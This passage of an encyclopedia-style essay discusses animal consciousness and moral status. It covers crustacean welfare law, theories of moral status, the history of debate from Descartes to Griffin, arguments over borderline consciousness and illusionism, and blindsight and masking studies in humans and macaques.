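# Animal Consciousness, Sentience and Self-Awareness as Grounds for Moral Concern

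## Moral status and the question of animal minds

Animal consciousness is subjective experience in animals other than humans. An animal is conscious when there is something it is like to be that animal, as there is something it is like for a person to taste salt or have a toothache. Philosophers, neuroscientists, psychologists and veterinary scientists disagree about which animals have such experience, how anyone could find out, and how the answers should affect the way people treat them. Three related concepts come up in these debates. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain, though some writers use the word for any experience at all. Self-awareness may mean awareness of one's body, thoughts, place in a group, or past and future. Personhood is the status, or the set of capacities such as reason, that many philosophers think gives a being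 the strongest moral claims.

Lawmakers in several places are deciding whether to let cooks boil lobsters alive. Two members of the New York City Council, Oswald Feliz and Harvey Epstein, have introduced a bill that would stop restaurants from boiling crabs and lobsters alive, according to *No Animal Deserves to Be Boiled Alive*, a petition page by the campaign group Species Unite. In Britain, Parliament recognised decapod crustaceans (including crabs, lobsters and prawns) as sentient in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. Its decision drew on a review by a team at the London School of Economics, which found strong evidence that these animals can experience pain, distress or harm and recommended against slaughter methods such as live boiling (LSE, 2021). The UK government's *Animal welfare strategy for England* (December 2025) promises guidance rather than a new ban. The guidance would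 clarify that live boiling "is not an acceptable killing method" under existing law. In July 2026, campaigners cited this promise in a letter to try to persuade the Welsh government to take the same line, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026).

Lobsters in boiling water struggle for about two minutes, according to Species Unite, and some shed limbs. If they are in agony throughout, most people would want the cook to have a very good reason. But their nerves might instead detect the heat and drive the struggle while they feel nothing. Detection of harm by the nervous system is called nociception, and it can happen without pain in people too, as when a hand pulls back from a hot stove before the burn starts to hurt. If lobsters have nociception without pain, they would thrash in exactly the same way but not suffer. *Animal welfare risks from commercial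 practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* (2025) leaves this possibility open. It refers to suffering only on the condition that the animals are sentient, and treats the evidence for their sentience as strong but incomplete.

Whether the cook does wrong depends both on what the lobster can feel and on whether feeling is what matters. Immanuel Kant held that we owe respect to beings who can set their own ends by reasoning. A follower of Kant could grant that the lobster is in agony and still deny that the cook owes it anything. Someone who thinks that every living thing has a claim on us could object to the killing even if the lobster feels nothing. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* records that both positions have had defenders.

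### What it is to matter morally

Philosophers call this second issue the question of moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines a being as having moral status if and only if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. Under the definition in the book chapter *Moral Status*, moral agents have obligations regarding how they treat such a being, and they have those obligations for its sake. A moral agent is someone who can act on moral reasons and whom others can blame for ignoring them. A moral patient is a being with moral status, whether or not it is also an agent. A newborn baby is a patient but not an agent, and so is a lobster if lobsters have any moral status. The chapter also proposes that only beings with interests, meaning beings for whom things can go well or badly, have moral status, which would explain why paintings and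 cars have none.

A duty to an animal is one we have for its sake, unlike a duty that merely concerns it. A museum visitor has a duty not to slash a painting, but owes it to the owner and the public. Kant thought of animals in roughly this way. He argued against cruelty to them because he thought cruel people develop habits that lead them to mistreat humans. If that were the only objection to boiling lobsters alive, it would not apply to a cook who ran no risk of becoming callous. A duty to the lobster would apply regardless of the effect on the cook's character. Virtue ethicists, who judge acts by the character they display, say that harming animals is incompatible with good character. Philosophers still dispute whether this reason is for the animal's sake or for the sake of the person's own virtue.

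Moral status means different things in different moral theories. For utilitarians, who hold that the best act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, a being has moral status if its pleasures and pains count towards that total. Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer, both utilitarians, made the capacity to suffer the test for moral status. Their opponents think that people have reasons to treat a being with moral status in certain ways, that these reasons are prior to total welfare and may conflict with maximising it, and that anyone who ignores them wrongs the being itself. If stunning equipment were expensive enough and diners happy enough, a utilitarian who counted all of a lobster's pain might still approve of boiling it alive without stunning. On the opposing view, the cook might still have wronged the lobster.

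### Full and partial status

Many philosophers outside utilitarianism allow that moral status comes in degrees. The highest degree is full moral status, which almost everyone now grants to adult humans without cognitive impairments. Its core is a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or making it suffer. Nobody may kill someone with full status to save several others, or for the sake of art or world peace, and the killer's pleasure does not count in favour of the act. The presumption may give way when very many lives are at stake, but even then those who act against it have strong reason to regret doing so. Some philosophers add a strong reason to give aid, and a smaller group adds a strong reason to treat such beings fairly. On this last view, a farmer need not worry about dividing food fairly between cows and chickens. All beings with full status have it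 equally, so killing an old man is as wrong as killing a young one, other things being equal, although the young man loses more years.

Partial moral status could differ from this in the strength of the reasons or in their number. There may be strong reasons not to kill a dog and very weak ones not to kill a fish, or a presumption against causing a chicken pain and none against killing it. The New York bill fits the last pattern, since it would still allow lobsters to be killed for food and regulate only how they die. But a stronger reason does not always indicate a higher status. Singer and the philosopher Jeff McMahan both hold, on different grounds, that death is much worse for an ordinary adult human than for most animals. On that view, the reason to save a human from death would be stronger than the reason to save a rabbit even if the two had the same status, because the human has more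 to lose. Kant and the animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan reject degrees of moral status and hold that a being either has it or does not.

Those who accept degrees of moral status disagree over what raises a being from one degree to the next. On a threshold view, all beings that have the relevant property at all, or have enough of it, have the same status. On a scalar view, more of the property brings more status. If the property were intelligence, a scalar theorist could easily explain why an ape ranks above a lobster, but would also have to accept that more intelligent people have a stronger right to life than less intelligent ones, which hardly anyone believes. A threshold theorist avoids that result but has to explain why a small difference in ability at the cut-off should make an enormous difference in protection.

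### Grounds and evidence

The dispute over the lobster involves two questions that people often confuse. One is which property gives a being moral status, and the other is how to tell whether a given animal has that property. Felt pain is a possible ground for moral status. A crab's guarding a wound, or ceasing to guard it after a dose of painkiller, is evidence of felt pain, but nobody supposes that guarding a wound matters for its own sake. *Animal Consciousness*, in the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, draws an analogy with gold, which early scientists identified by its shine and softness long before anyone knew its atomic make-up. Some of what they identified proved not to be gold. Similarly, researchers on animal minds use the word "marker" for a trait that raises the probability that an animal is conscious without proving it.

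Depending on the theory, an animal's intelligence can be either what gives it moral status or only evidence that it is sentient. Studies of dolphins, elephants and great apes have found sophisticated thinking, and many people conclude that these animals deserve better treatment. If reason grounds moral status, the studies bear directly on whether these animals have it. If sentience does, intelligence matters only so far as it makes feeling more probable, and an unintelligent animal that plainly feels pain has as good a claim to moral status as a highly intelligent one. Arguments for protecting intelligent species seldom make clear whether intelligence is meant as the ground of moral status or as evidence of sentience.

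People also treat a lack of evidence that an animal is conscious as showing that it isn't. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux regards verbal report as the gold standard of evidence about consciousness, and has argued that much of what looks like fearful behaviour in mammals, including humans, comes from brain circuits that play no part in conscious fear. This is a good reason to distrust quick inferences from behaviour, but not a reason to think that creatures that cannot report pain, such as babies, feel none.

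### Three requirements

A property must meet three requirements to be a ground for moral concern. There must be a fact about which animals have it (determinacy), people must be able to detect it (detectability), and it must matter morally (relevance).

There may be no definite answer to whether some animals are sentient. Veit (2026), in *Where Does Sentience Begin?*, calls the search for a sharp line between conscious and unconscious animals a mistake. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* raises a related difficulty. Sentience and cognitive sophistication both come in degrees, so a theory of moral status needs to justify how much of a property is enough as well as which property matters. There might be definite facts about whether dogs and sponges are sentient, but none for some animals in between. If lobsters were among those animals, the New York council could not find out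 by experiment whether they are sentient, because there would be no fact to discover.

A property is detectable if some observation could make it more or less probable that an animal has it, even if none could make it certain. An immaterial soul might exist, and might matter more than anything else, but believing in it does not help anyone decide which animals to spare. Some scientists doubt that consciousness is much easier to detect. Marian Stamp Dawkins, a leading figure in the study of animal welfare, wrote in 2012 that the explanatory gap is "as wide as ever". The usual reply is that nobody observes another person's experience either, yet everyone infers it because it best explains what people say and do. If consciousness explains some of what animals do, the same kind of inference is possible for them, though it is considerably weaker without speech as evidence.

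Whether a property is relevant to moral status is a matter for moral argument, and experiments cannot settle it. Nerve endings that respond to damage are easy to find under a microscope, but if nothing is felt, it is hard to see why they should matter. Species membership is also easy to establish, but whether it matters is a moral question. *The Moral Status of Animals*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens by asking whether something distinctive about humanity justifies giving moral status to humans and denying it to other animals. A common check is to apply the proposed property to humans. Newborn babies lack sophisticated reasoning, yet most people are more confident that babies matter than they are of any theory about reasoning.

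A property that is not morally relevant cannot ground moral status, however well it meets the other two requirements. Falling short on those two may be tolerable. When a property has no sharp boundary, lawmakers can draw one by convention and acknowledge that they have done so. They need a rule for acting on probabilities when there is little evidence about which animals have the property.

### From Descartes to Griffin

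Scepticism about animal feeling has been uncommon among the world's traditions. Hindu, Buddhist and Jain thinkers have long stressed the continuity between human and animal minds, and have usually connected it with rebirth, since a person might have been another sentient being in an earlier life or might become one in a later life. As a result, vegetarianism is widespread in these communities, though not all Hindu or Buddhist traditions require it, and some Jain monastics live on fruit and nuts, which people can gather without killing the plant. Jains believe plants have a form of sentience, whereas in Buddhist thought they are neither sentient nor alive.

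In Europe, René Descartes (1596–1650) set the terms of the modern debate by treating animals as mechanisms driven by reflexes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* describes his two arguments that they lack thought and reason. The first is that animals never combine words or signs to declare a thought, even though magpies and parrots have the organs for speech, while people born deaf invent signs of their own. The second is that although some animals outdo humans at particular tasks, they do not carry the skill over to new situations, as a creature acting on general principles would. A century later, David Hume argued that animals do think and reason, because they behave as people do when people learn from experience.

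Descartes's view of animal feeling is less clear than his reputation suggests. He accepted that animals have sensations, and held that mechanism was enough to explain them. He distinguished humans from animals by rational thought, and his categories do not match the modern idea of consciousness, so it is risky to credit him with the view that there is nothing it is like to be a dog. Veit reads him more severely. Veit and the philosopher Bryce Huebner proposed that, in a letter of 1646, Descartes considered whether no animals, some animals or all animals are sentient, and chose none, partly because "all" would include oysters and sponges, but their reading depends heavily on the word "sentient", which is theirs. The views of Descartes's followers are clearer. Nicolas Malebranche, for example, believed that animals could not suffer, and mechanists used that belief to justify cutting them open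 alive.

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859) and *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin tried to show that human and animal minds differ by degrees, relying heavily on anecdotes from correspondents. He also ran his own experiments, and his final book (1881) described some on how earthworms handle leaves, which he took to show considerable intelligence. Continuity between humans and animals makes it arbitrary to start by assuming that only humans are conscious. It does not prove that any particular animal is conscious, because close relatives can differ in their abilities, as humans and chimpanzees do in learning chess. In 1874 Darwin's ally Thomas Henry Huxley reported that a frog without large parts of its brain still made much the same movements, and concluded that consciousness has no effect on behaviour. If Huxley was right, no behaviour could be evidence of consciousness. William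 James replied in 1890 that pain goes with what harms the body and pleasure with what the body needs, a match that natural selection could produce only if pain and pleasure had effects.

The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan distrusted the anecdotes. In 1894 he proposed the rule now called Morgan's canon, which says that scientists should not explain an action by a "higher psychical faculty" if one that "stands lower in the psychological scale" will do. Later psychologists often took this as a warning against attributing consciousness to animals at all, but Morgan himself accepted mental continuity between humans and other animals. Margaret Floy Washburn, in her textbook *The Animal Mind* (1908), read the canon as advice to prefer simple conscious states to complex ones.

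Behaviourists such as John B. Watson, from 1913, and later B. F. Skinner rejected any explanation of behaviour by unobservable mental states. They never showed that animals have no experiences, but they left the question out of psychology, and most American psychologists did too for much of the twentieth century. In the 1970s Donald Griffin, a zoologist known for proving that bats navigate by echolocation, argued that scientists should take up the question again. He gave the name "cognitive ethology" to a programme that combined observation of animals in nature with the study of their minds, and he took flexible, versatile behaviour as the chief evidence of consciousness. His critics were severe, but researchers did return to the subject. They founded the journal *Animal Sentience* in 2016, and in 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers issued the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness.

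Some people who took up the subject were neuroscientists looking for new animals in which to study consciousness. Others wanted evidence to help defend animals in law. These aims are hard to reconcile, because many of the techniques that most excite neuroscientists are invasive, and Stevan Harnad, the editor of *Animal Sentience*, refuses to publish studies that harm their animal subjects.

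## Phenomenal consciousness and whether every animal either has it or lacks it

An animal is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that animal. This description comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), which uses the example of bats, most of which perceive the world mainly by sonar, judging an object's distance, size and movement from the echoes of their shrieks. Philosophers now use the term "phenomenal consciousness" to distinguish this from the other things "conscious" can mean.

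Nagel chose bats because they are mammals, and he assumed that everyone believes they have experiences, whereas people are less sure about wasps and flounders. But nobody can imagine what it is like for a bat to perceive by sonar. If I imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in my mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day, I learn only what it would be like for me to behave like a bat. Nagel still thought that bats have experiences. Martians might be just as unable to imagine human experience, but if they concluded that there was nothing precise it was like to be human, we would know that they were wrong.

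### Being awake, responding and reasoning

Doctors often use "conscious" to mean awake, but being awake is different from having experiences. Patients in a vegetative state after a severe brain injury still have cycles of sleeping and waking, though these cycles do not show whether the patients feel anything. People who are dreaming have experiences while asleep.

The word "conscious" can also mean responsive, or able to detect and react to things. If experimenters show people an image for about 30 milliseconds and then cover it with another pattern, most people don't consciously see the image, though it may influence what they do later. A crab that runs from a shadow is responsive, but its running does not by itself show that it has a visual experience of the shadow.

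In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block introduced a third notion, access consciousness. Information is access conscious when it is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action, including speech. Someone who sees rain through the window can use that information to decide to take an umbrella or to warn a friend. Normally there is also something it is like to see the rain, but that is a further fact about the person. According to the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2022), we could likewise settle whether animals and unresponsive patients use information rationally and still not know whether they feel any of it.

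Access consciousness could be evidence of phenomenal consciousness even if the two are distinct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to fever and influenza. People can have either without the other, but a fever is still a reason to suspect influenza. Similarly, flexible reasoning in an animal might be good evidence that it has experiences, if reasoning and experience are connected in the brain.

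### Definition by example

Consciousness does not seem to have parts from which anyone could build a definition, as we do when we define a rectangle as a four-sided figure with right angles. Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, adds that we cannot define it by its function either, as we define a heart as the organ that pumps blood, because researchers disagree about what consciousness does, or whether it does anything. Near-synonyms such as "stream of experience" raise the same disputes.

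Schwitzgebel therefore defines consciousness by example, much as one could explain "furniture" by listing tables, chairs and lamps and excluding sinks and toys. His positive examples include the look of a page, a headache, an imagined tune, fear after a near-accident, and dreams. His negative examples include the growth of fingernails, the absorption of fat in the gut, and a person's knowledge that six times four is twenty-four when they aren't thinking about it. Consciousness is the most obvious feature that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack. This works only if one feature stands out. A child who saw rectangles on the left of a page and other shapes on the right could in principle decide that "rectangle" meant a rectangle on the left, but children don't think like that, and Schwitzgebel trusts that adults will be equally quick to see which feature he means.

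Schwitzgebel's positive examples are all human, so his definition leaves open whether other species are conscious. If "conscious" meant sensitive to touch, a snail would be conscious by definition, and if it meant able to report on one's own mind, the snail would not be. He wants a concept that lets us wonder about the snail. But if we learn the concept only from human cases, we may not know what would count as the same feature in a very different animal.

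### Which animals, and what it is like for them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the Distribution Question, which is whether an animal has experiences, from the Phenomenological Question, which is what those experiences are like. Nagel assumed that bats are conscious but thought that science had no way to find out what their experiences are like.

We could infer that a bat feels something even if the privacy of experience keeps us from knowing how its sonar feels. If pain makes animals behave in characteristic ways, we could also learn something from their behaviour about what their pain is like. The philosopher Kristin Andrews wants researchers to ask what experience is like for all animals, without first trying to prove that each kind has any.

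Most people who ask which animals are conscious also assume that each animal either is or isn't. Several philosophers think this is false.

### The argument for borderline cases

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues that for some animals it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that there is something it is like to be them, just as a man who is losing his hair may at some point be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. He distinguishes this from having faint or blurred experiences. Someone who imagines a speckled hen without imagining any particular number of speckles is definitely having an experience, even though its content is vague.

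His argument has four premises:

1. Either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or there is a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious things, or there are borderline cases.
2. Something is conscious.
3. Not everything is conscious.
4. There is no sharp line.

It follows that there are borderline cases. The first premise is a matter of logic. Illusionists reject the second, and panpsychists, who think even electrons are conscious, reject the third. Schwitzgebel thinks most of them would still have to choose between a sharp line and borderline cases. A panpsychist has to say whether every pair of electrons is also conscious, and every scattered collection of particles. Most would say no, and they then need to explain where conscious combinations begin.

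The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that there is no sharp line between animals that are conscious and animals that are not. Theories of consciousness usually tie it to something that comes in degrees. On some theories an animal is conscious if its brain shares information widely enough, and on others if it can learn flexibly enough. But jellyfish and snails also use nerve signals to coordinate their whole bodies, and no particular amount of sharing seems to be the point where experience must begin.

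A defender of sharp lines could reply that consciousness begins suddenly, just as water cools gradually and then suddenly freezes. But when water freezes, many of its properties change together. Nothing comparable seems to happen every time a person falls asleep or goes under anaesthetic, and animals' abilities vary more or less continuously from species to species. Consciousness alone might change suddenly while memory, attention and behaviour stay nearly the same, but then it would make hardly any difference to what animals do, and we would have no way to detect when it begins.

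The change from having no experience to having some might instead be sudden but tiny, like the difference between having no money and having one penny. Some animal should then have the smallest possible amount of experience, but it is hard to say which. A lizard has complex vision, so if it sees consciously at all, it presumably sees more than a single grey dot. The same is true of ants and snails. Anyone who keeps looking for a simple enough creature ends up close to panpsychism.

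Which animals are borderline depends on which theory is right. If consciousness requires a sophisticated representation of oneself, social mammals and birds might be borderline. If it requires the sort of flexible learning found in bees but apparently not in sea hares, land snails and slugs might be.

### The light is either on or off

Many people find it hard to believe that an animal could be in between conscious and not conscious. We can imagine that a snail has some faint experience, or that it has none, but it is hard to see what a state in between would be. *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Michael Tye, compares faint experience to a dim light, which is still definitely on. The philosopher Michael Antony calls this the intuition of sharpness and bases an argument on it. Anyone who understands "bald"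 can imagine a series of men with less and less hair, including some borderline cases, but we can't imagine a similar series for consciousness. If we imagine the members of the series as having experiences, they are all conscious already. If we describe only their brains, we rely on some theory of how brains produce consciousness, which the ordinary concept doesn't include.

Schwitzgebel replies that Antony's demand is impossible to meet, because imagining a borderline state from the inside would mean imagining what it is definitely like to be in a state that is not definitely like anything. A schoolchild who rejected imaginary numbers because nobody can count 3*i* sheep would be using the wrong test. At most, Antony has shown that our grasp of the concept of consciousness is incomplete. People in 1500 had an incomplete grasp of "gold" and "alive", but they still used both words to refer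 to real things.

The reply seems right. Nagel showed that there can be experiences we cannot imagine, and it would be strange if our imagination were a better guide to the boundary of experience than to its variety. But the reply only removes an objection. The positive case for borderline animals depends on the claim that consciousness is, or at least arises in step with, something gradual in the brain. Someone more certain of the intuition that consciousness is all or nothing than of this claim can reject the claim instead.

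Tye tries to reconcile the intuition that consciousness is sharp, with no borderline cases, with the apparent vagueness of which animals have it. He thinks consciousness has a sharp ingredient, which all matter has, but that it is often vague whether an animal's brain arranges matter in the right way to produce experience. This preserves the intuition but implies that even stones have a precursor of consciousness. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher who writes on animal evolution, accepts borderline cases because he finds it harder to believe that consciousness appeared suddenly.

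Borderline cases of consciousness might matter little in practice, because there may be few or no living species among them. Birch calls this kind of indeterminacy mild. Similarly, when the layered cortex of mammals was evolving, some ancestors presumably had brains that were borderline cases, but every mammal alive today definitely has a neocortex. Schwitzgebel is less confident that so few living species are borderline, and allows that the grey area might extend from jellyfish to lizards.

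### Carruthers: no fact of the matter

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that the problem extends to all nonhuman animals. He accepts global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once, including those for memory, planning and speech. In *The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), he adds that consciousness is nothing more than the broadcasting of perceptual content.

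Carruthers argues that broadcasting in adult humans is all or nothing. Neural activity either reaches a threshold and spreads across the brain, or it doesn't. Monkeys, salmon and honeybees have systems that resemble the human workspace in some ways and to some degree. But consciousness does not come in degrees, because even a person who is half awake is definitely experiencing something. To decide whether a salmon is conscious, we would need to know how closely its brain must resemble ours. Carruthers thinks we could not find this out. We get the concept of consciousness by attending to our own experiences, and this does not determine where the boundary falls among other minds. Any boundary we drew would therefore be a choice rather than a discovery.

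Carruthers, in *The Positive Semantic Argument*, reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. Suppose you visit part of a city and think, "This is the sort of neighbourhood where we should live." Even if you can't say what you like about it, there is an answer to whether another neighbourhood is of that sort, because it depends on what you would think if you went there. When you think of your own pain and wonder whether a monkey has states like *this*, the equivalent test is what you would judge if you had the monkey's states. But a mind with the monkey's states and your capacity to think about them would no longer be a monkey's mind, so the test gives no answer for the monkey as it is.

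Carruthers accepts the same conclusion for human infants and for some adults with brain damage, and does not find it worrying. He thinks that once we know how a salmon perceives, learns and decides, there is nothing left to find out. He also denies that consciousness is what matters morally. In his lecture slides *The problem of animal consciousness*, Carruthers (2018) tells researchers to "stop asking whether animals are conscious", but he does not claim that animals lack consciousness.

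### Replies to Carruthers

In *Global Workspace Theory and Animal Consciousness* (2020), Birch accuses Carruthers of a double standard. We ordinarily think that consciousness does not come in degrees and that every creature definitely has it or definitely lacks it. Carruthers treats the first belief as beyond revision but rejects the second. If science can overturn one of them, it might overturn the other, and salmon might turn out to be conscious to a lesser degree. Birch also thinks it is too early to rule out that consciousness depends on some core broadcasting mechanism that other animals definitely share.

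Carruthers's claim about human brains is also open to doubt. Schwitzgebel cites experiments in which people's responses and brain activity fell between the usual conscious and unconscious patterns. If broadcasting is sometimes partial in humans, Carruthers has to accept either that consciousness has borderline cases or that there is sometimes no fact about adult human experience, too.

*The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy* addresses his account of the concept. When we attend to our experiences, we also notice some of what they allow us to do. Scientists could use these links between experiences and abilities to identify the workspace by abilities that humans and other animals share, so the concept would give some guidance about other animals too.

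Eric Thomson made a simpler objection to Carruthers in the comments under *The Negative Semantic Argument*. He said that experiences are real, so a theory that cannot identify which creatures have them is incomplete. Carruthers replied that this begs the question by assuming that experience is more than what science can describe from the outside. I don't think that is quite fair to Thomson, because someone could agree that experience is wholly physical and still expect a finished theory to identify which physical thing it is.

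Whether every animal either has phenomenal consciousness or lacks it depends largely on whether pointing to experiences is like pointing to gold before anyone knew its atomic make-up. If human experiences have a common underlying nature, neuroscientists might find it and then look for it in salmon. Carruthers thinks the comparison fails, because thinking of an experience as *this* doesn't commit a person to any view about what underlies it.

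David Papineau, a philosopher who also takes consciousness to be physical, describes a version of the problem that would remain even if neuroscience succeeded. Suppose scientists found that conscious states in humans always involve a certain function, such as broadcasting, and that a certain type of cortical circuit always carries it out. When we attend to our own experiences, we pick out the function and the circuit together. An octopus might have the function without the circuit. Papineau compares this to a people who had a word for whale oil before traders brought them a petroleum product that looked and burned the same. Their past use of the word may not settle whether it covers the new product.

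Nicholas Shea suggests that a concept refers to whatever explains the success of the predictions we make with it. For instance, we can predict that people will probably remember what they consciously saw and forget what they saw unconsciously. Birch doubts that this settles whether the concept of consciousness refers to a function or a brain circuit, because both explain the memories equally well, one in terms of psychology and the other in terms of neurons. Papineau does not need the premise that consciousness is all or nothing, so Birch's charge of a double standard does not apply to him. If Papineau is right, there may be no fact about whether birds, fish, insects or octopuses are conscious, and Birch thinks their moral claims would then be indeterminate too.

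### Illusionism

Illusionists such as Keith Frankish and Daniel Dennett go further and deny that phenomenal consciousness exists, even in humans. *The Realist Dilemma* (Beghetto, 2024) describes the strong form of illusionism, on which people mistakenly believe that their experiences have special what-it-is-like properties. On this view, these experiences have only "quasi-phenomenal" properties, real features that we typically mistake for phenomenal ones.

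Frankish argues that people who believe in consciousness face a dilemma. Either they mean something private, infallibly known and non-physical, which probably doesn't exist, or they mean something so modest, such as a tendency to make certain judgements, that they have changed the subject. Schwitzgebel thinks defining consciousness by example avoids both problems. Someone who points to headaches and dreams as examples neither claims that they are non-physical nor reduces them to judgements.

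If illusionism is true, neither lobsters nor humans are phenomenally conscious. *Does illusionism imply skepticism of animal consciousness?* (Dung, 2022) argues that this would still leave scientists something to study in animals. A sceptic about animal consciousness thinks that humans have something most animals lack, whereas illusionists think that humans lack it too. Something still goes on in a person who says that a burn hurts, and scientists can investigate which animals have the same thing going on in them. Dung proposes that they look for these quasi-phenomenal properties. Illusionism would not excuse cruelty to animals either, because if phenomenal consciousness does not exist, it cannot be what makes human suffering matter.

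This is a good defence of the research. An experiment on whether crabs guard their wounds would be the same whether or not illusionism was true. But the defence does not get rid of indeterminacy. Quasi-phenomenal properties are those that *we* mistake for phenomenal ones, and a crab probably has no beliefs about its experiences. If the crab only needs to have the underlying feature, the illusionist has to say how similar the feature must be to ours, which is the difficulty Carruthers raised about the salmon.

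### Which premises decide the dispute

Dualists, who think consciousness is a special non-physical property, can avoid most of these problems. Birch notes that they face no puzzle about what the concept of consciousness refers to. This makes it easier for them to hold that there is a fact about whether each animal is conscious, but they have trouble explaining how anyone could find out which animals are.

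If consciousness is physical, the absence of borderline cases would be surprising, since brains evolved gradually and our failure to imagine such cases is poor evidence against them. There could still be plain facts about whether dogs and sponges are conscious. The claim that there are no such facts about any nonhuman animal, or about any animal outside the mammals, needs a further premise about how people's concept of their own experience gets its meaning, and that premise is much less secure than the claim that brains evolved gradually. It could also lose support if neuroscientists found that human experiences share one underlying mechanism and that the same mechanism operates in salmon.

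## Evidence of consciousness from human studies and theories

Only humans can say what they see and feel, so researchers who want to use an ability as a marker of consciousness in animals have to check it in humans first. If people manage a task only when they also report an experience, a crow or bee's success at it is some evidence that the animal has experiences too. That evidence is much weaker if people can do the task without any experience. This validation problem is hard because people do so much unconsciously. Crump and Birch, in *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals*, mention drivers who drift off and keep driving without conscious control.

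### What people do without seeing

Blindsight is the best-known case of people responding to things they say they cannot perceive. People with damage to the primary visual cortex (V1), an area at the back of the brain that receives most visual signals before the rest of the cortex does, say that they see nothing in part of their visual field. When experimenters ask them to guess, however, they can locate a light there, tell which way it is moving and avoid obstacles (Tamietto, Orsenigo and Chittka, 2026, *Bees, blindsight, and consciousness*). Anyone who saw only this behaviour would assume that the patient could see. Researchers have described counterparts in touch, smell and hearing.

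Masking, in which a second pattern quickly covers an image so that people don't consciously see it, has a similar effect in people with healthy brains. In one task, experimenters show people the word SPICE, then ask them to complete SPI to make a different word. If SPICE stays on the screen long enough to be seen, people usually avoid it and write something like SPIKE. If a mask hides it, they tend to write SPICE. Because seeing the word consciously has the opposite effect to registering it unconsciously, experimenters can tell the two apart without asking people what they saw.

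Even in humans, scientists disagree about what counts as not seeing something. *New methods, old questions*, a 2025 review, contrasts two standards. Under the subjective standard, an image is unseen if the viewer reports no awareness of it. The objective standard also requires that the viewer do no better than chance at guessing what it was. In *Subliminal Semantic Processing of Grasping Actions*, a 2026 masking experiment, the hidden words met both standards. Participants reported no experience of them and guessed correctly 50.2% of the time. Blindsight patients meet only the subjective standard, because they guess well. They may see nothing, or they may have faint experiences that they do not think worth reporting. *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* (2025) raises a similar worry about brain measures, which depend on how sure people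 want to be before they say they saw something.

### Monkeys with damage to V1

In the 1990s Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig looked for blindsight in rhesus macaques that had lost V1 on one side of the brain. *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) describes their two tasks. In the first, a monkey pressed a square in the middle of a touchscreen, a light flashed in one of the corners, and the monkey earned a reward by touching that corner. The monkeys were right more than 90% of the time, even when the flash fell on the affected side of their vision. In the second, some trials had no flash, and the monkey then had to touch a white square that stood for "blank". The monkeys also touched this square after flashes on the affected side. *Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight* (1997) reports this result for all three monkeys tested, with lights bright enough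 for a healthy eye to detect. Human patients with blindsight similarly point accurately at a light while denying that they see it.

If the damage took away the monkeys' conscious sight, they must have had it before. Mole and Kelly objected in 2006 that the monkeys may have seen the flashes in the easy task and overlooked them in the harder one. The blank trials added a rule to remember, and people who are concentrating hard often fail to notice things at the edge of their vision. Allen-Hermanson accepts that the experiments do not rule this out, but thinks that damage to V1 is unlikely to impair working memory. Having monkeys make both responses to the same flash would address this objection.

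The psychologist Cecilia Heyes and others doubt the method. The monkey may touch the white square to report seeing nothing, or the touch may be another learned response to information that the monkey processes unconsciously. Crump and Birch (2022), in *Animal Consciousness: The Interplay of Neural and Behavioural Evidence*, conclude that the experiment will not convince a sceptic. They think it bears more directly on whether conscious sight in monkeys, if they have it, depends on the same brain areas as ours.

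The similarity is still some evidence of conscious experience in monkeys. In both humans and monkeys, damage in the same place removes one ability and leaves another intact, and in humans the loss of ability is accompanied by a loss of experience. A sceptic has to suppose that in monkeys the damage removes something other than experience, with the same effects on these abilities.

### Cues that monkeys see and cues they miss

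In *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021) gave four healthy macaques and 145 adult humans the same task of finding a target that appeared at one of two places on a screen. Just before the target, a cue flashed at the other place, so anyone who noticed the pattern could predict where the target would be. The cue lasted either 250 milliseconds, long enough to see, or only 17 or 33 milliseconds.

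Both species found the target faster after long cues than after cues that predicted nothing. They were slower after short cues, apparently because the flash drew their attention to the wrong side and they did not learn to use it. The humans reported that they had not seen the short cues. The monkeys showed the same reversal, so the experimenters inferred that they too were aware of the long cues but not the short ones.

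But a long cue is also a stronger signal, which may make it easier to learn from whether or not anyone experiences it. Ben-Haim and colleagues tested this by telling some of the human participants about the hidden cues partway through. Many of them then began to see the cues and did nearly as well as they had with long ones, although the cues were no stronger. Researchers can't tell a monkey about the cues, so the conclusion about monkeys rests on their similarity to humans. Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, calls the argument circular, because the dispute is about whether an animal that responds like a human also has similar experiences.

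The charge of circularity seems too harsh in the case of macaques. Their brains are like ours in many other ways, so an explanation that fails for humans is less likely to hold for them. But this reply is weaker for animals whose brains are less like ours. Even in rats, masking does not reliably produce the human pattern, and an analogy with human brains would provide little evidence about crabs and bees.

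### Neurons in crows

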